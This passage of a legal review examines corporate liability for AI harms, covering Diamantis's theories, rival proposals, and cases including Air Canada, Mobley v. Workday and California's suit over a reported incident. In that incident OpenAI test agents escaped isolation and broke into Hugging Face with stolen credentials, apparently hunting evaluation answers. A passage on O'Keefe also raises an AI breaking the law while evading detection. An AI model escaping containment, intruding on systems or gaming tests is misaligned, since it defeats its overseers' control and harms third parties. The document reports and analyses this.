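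The two approaches may also treat a careful fund differently. Suppose its compliance staff monitor the program's orders, discover the trick on the first day and switch the program off. The fund would still be liable on the Duke approach, because good compliance efforts are no defense under respondeat superior. On the 2020 approach, a court could count the quick response as part of the fund's conduct and decline to infer intent.

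The Duke approach is easier for judges to adopt because it relies on rules they already use. But it also brings back the rule for mental states that Diamantis had called a very poor measure of corporate fault a year earlier, while the 2021 article left room for a better measure.

In a 2026 post for the NYU *Journal of Law & Business*, Brady opposes stretching respondeat superior to cover AI. There is a good case for that view. Respondeat superior makes an employer liable for a wrong its employee committed by breaching a legal duty, and algorithms have no legal duties. The risk of being personally sued or jailed also gives employees a reason to refuse unlawful orders, but software faces no such risk.

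Diamantis could reply that he would treat algorithms as employees only for the purpose of liability, so nobody would owe them wages or holidays. He could add that few victims collect anything from an employee personally, and that judges have extended the rule before, from civil wrongs to crimes by companies. His answer to the point about duties is weaker, since a court would have to pretend that the algorithm could break a duty. The 2021 account avoids this pretense by treating the algorithm more like the company's hand, so that the duty belongs only to the company.

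### Criteria for a better model

A year after the Duke article, Diamantis seemed less sure that anyone had found the right model. *Vicarious Liability for AI* starts from the two ways lawyers usually think about harm. If a typhoon injures someone, the victim bears the loss and nobody is punished. If a person does it, that person may have to pay or go to prison. Algorithms fit neither pattern, as they are "trainable artifacts with 'off' switches", but there is usually a company or a person behind them. Diamantis wants that company or person to answer for the harm, and he sets out criteria for a rule that would achieve this. The rule should produce good outcomes, have a realistic chance of adoption, and reflect values that programmers care about, such as explainability. Most available models fail, but he thinks their failures point toward a better one.

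His own models have mixed results by these standards. The 2020 approach should produce good outcomes, since it removes the advantage a company gains by replacing a trader with a program. But it does little to encourage explainability. If a court judges the program by its outward behavior, a fund gains little by building one that people can understand, and doing so may even give prosecutors more evidence. The simulated market would help, because a fund that understood its program could predict the test result. The Duke approach is more likely to be adopted, but its outcomes are worse to the extent that it punishes companies with good compliance programs.

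### Negligence without a mind

Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, considers negligence, a kind of fault that doesn't require intent or knowledge. Negligence usually means failing to take the care a reasonable person would take, but it is hard to say what a reasonable algorithm would do. Comparing an algorithm only with people would become too lenient as algorithms improve, and comparing it only with other algorithms wouldn't work while there are few of them. He proposes comparing it with both. An algorithm would be negligent if it causes injury more often than the people and AI systems that do the same thing, taken together.

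Suppose people drive 90 million miles in a city and have four crashes per million miles, while self-driving cars drive 10 million miles and have two per million. Together they have 380 crashes in 100 million miles, or 3.8 per million. A new self-driving system with 3.5 crashes per million would meet the standard. If self-driving cars later cover half of the miles and nothing else changes, the combined rate falls to 3.0, and the same system would be negligent. Diamantis counts this as an advantage, because the standard for AI rises as AI gets better.

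He also claims that the standard encourages companies to release all the algorithms that make people safer overall, and only those, but the numbers don't quite support this. At the start, a system with 3.9 crashes per million would prevent crashes if it replaced human drivers, who have 4.0, but it would count as negligent. A system with 3.0 would pass even if it replaced an older system with 2.0 and so caused more crashes. The claim holds if each new system replaces driving of average safety, but it could replace driving that is safer or more dangerous.

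Anyone who wants to call a machine careless has to decide what to compare it with, and that choice is difficult. Ramakrishnan, in a 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, lists a "baseline problem" among the objections to vicarious liability for AI. Diamantis's formula at least gives courts a definite baseline, but it needs a lot of data. American roads see a little more than one death per hundred million miles, and Uber's test fleet had driven only a few million miles when one of its cars killed Elaine Herzberg. That single death moved the fleet's fatality rate from zero to far above the national rate. Courts could count minor crashes as well, but these may be poor evidence of how a car behaves when a pedestrian crosses the road at night.

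The negligence standard complements the 2021 article. The 2021 test would establish that Uber drove into Herzberg, and the 2025 standard would then determine whether it drove negligently. The standard also keeps the fault requirement that Diamantis wanted. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI* quotes him saying that proposals such as strict liability "dampen innovation" and put domestic firms at a disadvantage in the international technology race.

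Diamantis didn't give up on corporate intent when he wrote *Reasonable AI*, though. He posted a first version in October 2023, around the time of the essay on vicarious liability, and the two address different problems. The standard doesn't help against the hedge fund, because spoofing requires intent, and a prosecutor can't replace intent with evidence that the fund cancels orders at a higher rate than other traders. For crimes that require intent, the 2020 article is still his best answer.

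### Finding fault in the machine

Unlike Diamantis, Huberman (2021) says in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* that the machine itself does wrong. He would hold the deployer liable for wrongful harm that an autonomous machine causes in the course of its deployment, much as an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of employment. To show that a machine can commit a wrong, he takes what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the "intentional stance" toward it, explaining what it does as if it had beliefs and goals. The machine would be what Huberman calls a pure legal agent, which could do wrong on the deployer's behalf without being a legal person.

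Huberman wants liability to depend on wrongdoing because he sees the law of civil wrongs as a way for one person to repair a wrongful loss he or she has caused another. If nobody acted wrongfully, there is no wrongful loss to repair, and the victim of an unpredictable machine is in the same position as the victim of a storm. He also rejects the comparison with explosives or wild animals, for which the law imposes strict liability, because a self-driving car may well be safer than a human driver.

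His approach is more convincing for accidents than for crimes. As he points out, negligence concerns outward conduct, not inner character. To say that a car drove carelessly, a court only has to compare its driving with a standard. Saying that a program intended to deceive other traders is a bigger step. Huberman also limits his theory to physical machines that can injure people or damage property, so it doesn't cover the hedge fund's program.

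In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch consider going further and punishing the AI itself. They discuss "hard AI crimes", in which an AI system does something that would be criminal if a person did it, and no human is to blame. They argue that quick philosophical objections don't rule out punishment, and that convicting an AI might deter companies and express society's condemnation. But they reject the idea because it would have drawbacks of its own and require radical legal change. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, including new crimes of negligence in designing, testing and operating AI. Diamantis also rejects punishing algorithms. His main difference from Abbott and Sarch is that he looks to the company rather than first to the people responsible for the system.

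### Failing to prevent the harm

A legislature could also make it a crime for a company to fail to prevent the harm, which avoids the question of what the company intended. Britain did this for bribery in 2010 and for fraud in 2023. If someone who works for a company pays a bribe to win it business, the company is guilty unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The prosecutor doesn't have to show that any director knew about the bribe. A 2026 proposal would create a similar offense for AI companies.

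For the hedge fund, this might produce a fairer result than any of Diamantis's approaches. A fund that never checked its program's orders would be guilty, but one that monitored them properly and still missed the spoofing would have a defense. The conviction would also match what the fund did wrong, since nobody there set out to deceive the market but they did let a program trade without watching it. Diamantis might object that a company which earned millions by spoofing deserves to be convicted of spoofing, as a company with human traders would be, because otherwise it could still get a lesser conviction by automating.

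The British offenses would not cover the fund as written, because they require a person connected with the company to commit the underlying crime. A version for AI would have to define the harm without relying on anybody's intent. That is difficult for spoofing, because only intent distinguishes a spoof from an honest order that a trader later cancels. A legislature would have to either ban certain patterns of orders or let courts infer a purpose from the program's behavior, as Diamantis proposed in 2020.

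## Would other rules work better, and what has the law done so far?

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove carelessness. That would help them a good deal, because the evidence is usually on the company's own servers and may take experts to interpret. Economists who study accidents also argue that having to pay for every accident would give a company reason to consider whether it runs too many cars or trading programs. A company liable only for carelessness has little reason to do so, because it pays nothing for accidents that happen despite reasonable care.

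American law uses strict liability sparingly. Diamantis notes that civil law mostly reserves it for abnormally dangerous activities, animals and defective products, and that criminal law disfavors it. His worry that strict liability would discourage innovation is more serious when much of the benefit goes to people other than the company. If a company's delivery robots do a million dollars' worth of good and two million dollars' worth of damage, the rule is meant to slow them down. But suppose a self-driving car replaces drunk drivers, and the main beneficiaries are pedestrians who never learn they were in danger. The company would pay for all the harm and collect only part of the gain, so it might abandon a car that does more good than harm.

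Diamantis is right that a court would still have to decide whose algorithm it was, but this is a reason to combine the two rules. The court could use the beneficial-control account to identify the company that acted, and a legislature could decide which harms require proof of fault. It might drop the requirement when a machine injures a stranger, for example, and keep it when a chatbot gives bad advice.

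### How far existing law can go

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) doubts that AI needs a new theory of liability. He thinks many scholars simply assume that AI is unlike anything courts have dealt with. For instance, they point out that it can be hard to tell whether an opaque system caused an injury. But courts face much the same uncertainty in medical malpractice cases, where a patient might not have recovered even with proper treatment.

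Herbosch would make smaller changes. One is to classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect instead of a design defect. This would help plaintiffs considerably, because American courts generally hold makers liable for manufacturing defects even if they were careful. He sees special difficulties mainly with very complex systems and with systems whose benefits go largely to outsiders, like the pedestrians above.

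Herbosch is probably right about many physical injuries, including those that killed Wanda Holbrook and Elaine Herzberg. But he writes about tort law, the law of civil wrongs, so his analysis doesn't help a prosecutor who must prove that the company itself did something. He also limits his analysis to AI built for specific tasks, and companies now run much more general agents.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, are less confident in existing law, though they too want liability to rest with people and their organizations. Suppose a user asks an AI for a report on market trends, and the AI sets up a team of smaller programs that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user made a lawful request, and the developer built a general-purpose tool. Each can argue that the AI's autonomy frees them from liability.

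Mukherjee and Chang would have the court examine the system's goals, its ability to predict consequences and its safeguards as stand-ins for intent, foresight and reasonable care. The court would then map how the programs were connected to the people and companies that developed, adapted, deployed and used them, and divide the blame accordingly.

This could work well alongside Diamantis's account, which doesn't settle the question of fault. But on its own, it gives the court no basis for finding fault if everyone on the map made reasonable choices.

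### Requiring the AI to obey the law

Cullen O'Keefe (2022), in *Law-Following AI 4*, wants AI systems themselves to follow the law. O'Keefe worked at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity. He gives four reasons not to rely on vicarious liability:

- An AI that only wants to save its company from liability can break the law and avoid detection.
- Scholars still disagree about whether and how vicarious liability applies to AI.
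- Human employees are usually liable themselves, as well as their employers, so an AI would be under fewer constraints than a person in the same job.
- An AI that can work out whether an act would make its company liable must already be able to judge whether the act is illegal. It would be simpler to have it avoid illegal acts.

O'Keefe considers the last reason decisive, but it depends on liability working through the AI's own calculations. In Diamantis's account, liability works through the company. A company that expects to pay for its AI's wrongs has a reason to build AI that follows the law. Without liability or some other penalty, it has much less reason to spend money on this. A design requirement also does not compensate victims when it fails.

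The point about detection is more troubling for Diamantis. If an AI considers only expected liability, a 90 percent chance of escaping detection makes that liability 90 percent lower. Hiding an illegal act doesn't make it legal, so the chance of escaping detection gives an AI that really follows the law no more reason to break it. But developers can't yet reliably build such an AI.

### Does liability make companies more careful?

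Diamantis expects companies that have to answer for their algorithms to prevent more harm, as employers do by training and supervising their staff. In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt doubts the comparison because the usual ways to control an agent, which are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, may not work on AI agents whose decisions can't be interpreted and whose speed and scale make them impossible to follow. In his example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months, without saying which methods are off limits. The user may also be unable to watch what the agent does.

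A company that faces liability has the same difficulty. If it can't understand what its agents are doing, the threat of damages won't make it much better at supervising them. But even without understanding their decisions, it can cut them off from the internet, slow them down, run fewer of them or wait before releasing them. Kolt includes liability among his principles for governing agents, but if he is right about monitoring, liability will work more by making companies hold agents back than by making them supervise agents well. That is closer to the slowdown Diamantis wanted to avoid.

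Some harms are also too large for a company to pay for. Suppose a developer is worth $1 billion, and its model has a 2 percent chance of causing $100 billion in damage. A precaution that reduced the chance to 1 percent would prevent $1 billion in expected harm. But the developer cannot lose more than it has, so to its shareholders the precaution is worth only 1 percent of $1 billion, or $10 million. If the precaution costs $50 million, a developer seeking only profit will not take it.

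Neither the beneficial-control account nor strict liability addresses this. A legislature could require insurance, although insurers might refuse to cover the worst risks. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that companies pay for the larger risk while they still can. For the largest risks, a regulator who can stop a project beforehand is likely to be more useful than a court that can only award damages later.

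### What courts and lawmakers have done

No court seems to have adopted Diamantis's test or held a company liable for an AI's conduct on the ground that the AI was its employee. Some have reached similar results without a general theory. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt, a passenger whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He separately found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Diamantis would also decide whether the act was the airline's before deciding whether the airline was at fault, but Rivers did this without an account of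 control and benefit.

California has since ruled out Air Canada's argument by statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff can't defend themselves by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm, or blame someone else. The law doesn't create a new claim, so a plaintiff must still show, for example, that the company was careless. Diamantis would go further and let the plaintiff argue that the company itself did the harmful thing.

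The most important American case so far is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. They all rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. Federal laws against job discrimination cover "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley argued that employers had made Workday their agent by letting it screen applicants.

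Judge Rita Lin allowed part of the suit to proceed in July 2024. In *Algorithm as Agent* (2026), Kirin Chang reports that Lin described the software as "participating in the decisionmaking process" rather than just applying the employers' criteria. Lin also saw nothing in the statutes that distinguishes delegating a task to a machine from delegating it to a person.

In this theory the agent is Workday, not its software. Respondeat superior passes liability from an employee up to the employer, whereas Mobley's theory makes the agent itself liable, as if it were the employer. Lin still had to treat the software's recommendations as Workday's own acts, and she apparently didn't find this difficult. Her ruling supports Diamantis's view that companies act through their algorithms, but it weakens his claim that existing law can't recognize this. However, she dismissed the claims of intentional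 discrimination. The surviving claims are for disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. Mobley therefore doesn't address the question of mental state, which Diamantis's account also leaves open.

Chang sees control as the weak point in Mobley's theory, because an agent must be subject to the employer's control and employers can't inspect Workday's decision rules. He answers that employers keep the right of control because they can cancel the contract, reconfigure or disable features, audit the results and override individual decisions. Diamantis would have courts look for similar powers, so under Diamantis's test both Workday and the employer might have rejected Mobley. Some courts also require much less control for an agent than for an employee, which makes agency easier to prove there than employment.

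In May 2025 Lin let the age discrimination claim go ahead as a nationwide collective action. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period. The company then argued that a precedent allowing applicants to bring such claims depended on courts deferring to a federal agency, a practice the Supreme Court had ended in 2024. Lin disagreed, and in March 2026 Workday asked for permission to appeal immediately. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

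### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Agents running on the models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents carried out the attack over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents got into five customer datasets and seemed to be looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

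California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on two legal theories. The first is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. Xinhua reports that the company had disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but acknowledged more than 80 to investigators. The second theory is public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta argues that people who rely on the internet shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from OpenAI's experiments. He wants court-ordered changes, the surrender of profits and $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

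Bonta writes of "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", which is how Diamantis would describe it. But Bonta's case is mostly about human decisions. He alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed protections from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. He can argue this without proving that the company itself broke into anything. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit singles the company out for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. That may help show that the problem is hard to solve, but it also suggests that OpenAI could have foreseen it. The court has not yet ruled.

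Other plaintiffs have sued OpenAI over its products. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, lists strict product liability for defective design and failure to warn, along with several kinds of negligence. Hugging Face would find a product liability claim difficult because the experimental models were not on the market.

Hugging Face could sue for negligence, but its losses were probably financial, such as the cost of investigating the break-in, and negligence law often doesn't compensate strangers for purely financial loss. The federal computer crime statute lets victims recover such costs, but only if the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, and no human at OpenAI seems to have done that. The accountability gap looks real here, and the beneficial-control account would close part of it.

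OpenAI designed the models and ran the tests. Diamantis looks for the power to prevent an injury, and OpenAI could have isolated the agents properly or not run the test. The agents' conduct may therefore still be attributable to OpenAI even if it lost control of them, as the complaint claims. AB 316 wouldn't settle this point, since it only stops a defendant from using the AI's autonomy as a defense.

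Benefit is harder to establish. OpenAI gains from testing its models, which is enough on Diamantis's broad measure. But it gained nothing from the break-in itself, and stolen answers would have made the test useless. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the agents were looking for answers to evaluation tasks and not following their assigned roles. An employer might say the same of an employee on a private errand. But the agents were trying to do well at a task OpenAI had set, more like a salesman who lies to meet his quota, and employers are usually liable for that. OpenAI could reply that the salesman's lies bring in money, while the agents were cheating OpenAI itself. A court would have to choose whether to look for a benefit from the testing as a whole or from the break-in alone.

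If the court attributed the break-in to OpenAI, Hugging Face could say that OpenAI had accessed its servers. So could California, which may rely on breaches of other laws to show that a business practice was unlawful. Both would still have to prove intent. The complaint describes earlier warnings. EconoTimes reports allegations that agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public software repository, in May and June. If OpenAI's staff knew about this and continued the tests anyway, a court might find them reckless. But recklessness isn't enough under the hacking statute, so the court would have to infer the company's intent from what the agents did, as Diamantis proposed in 2020.
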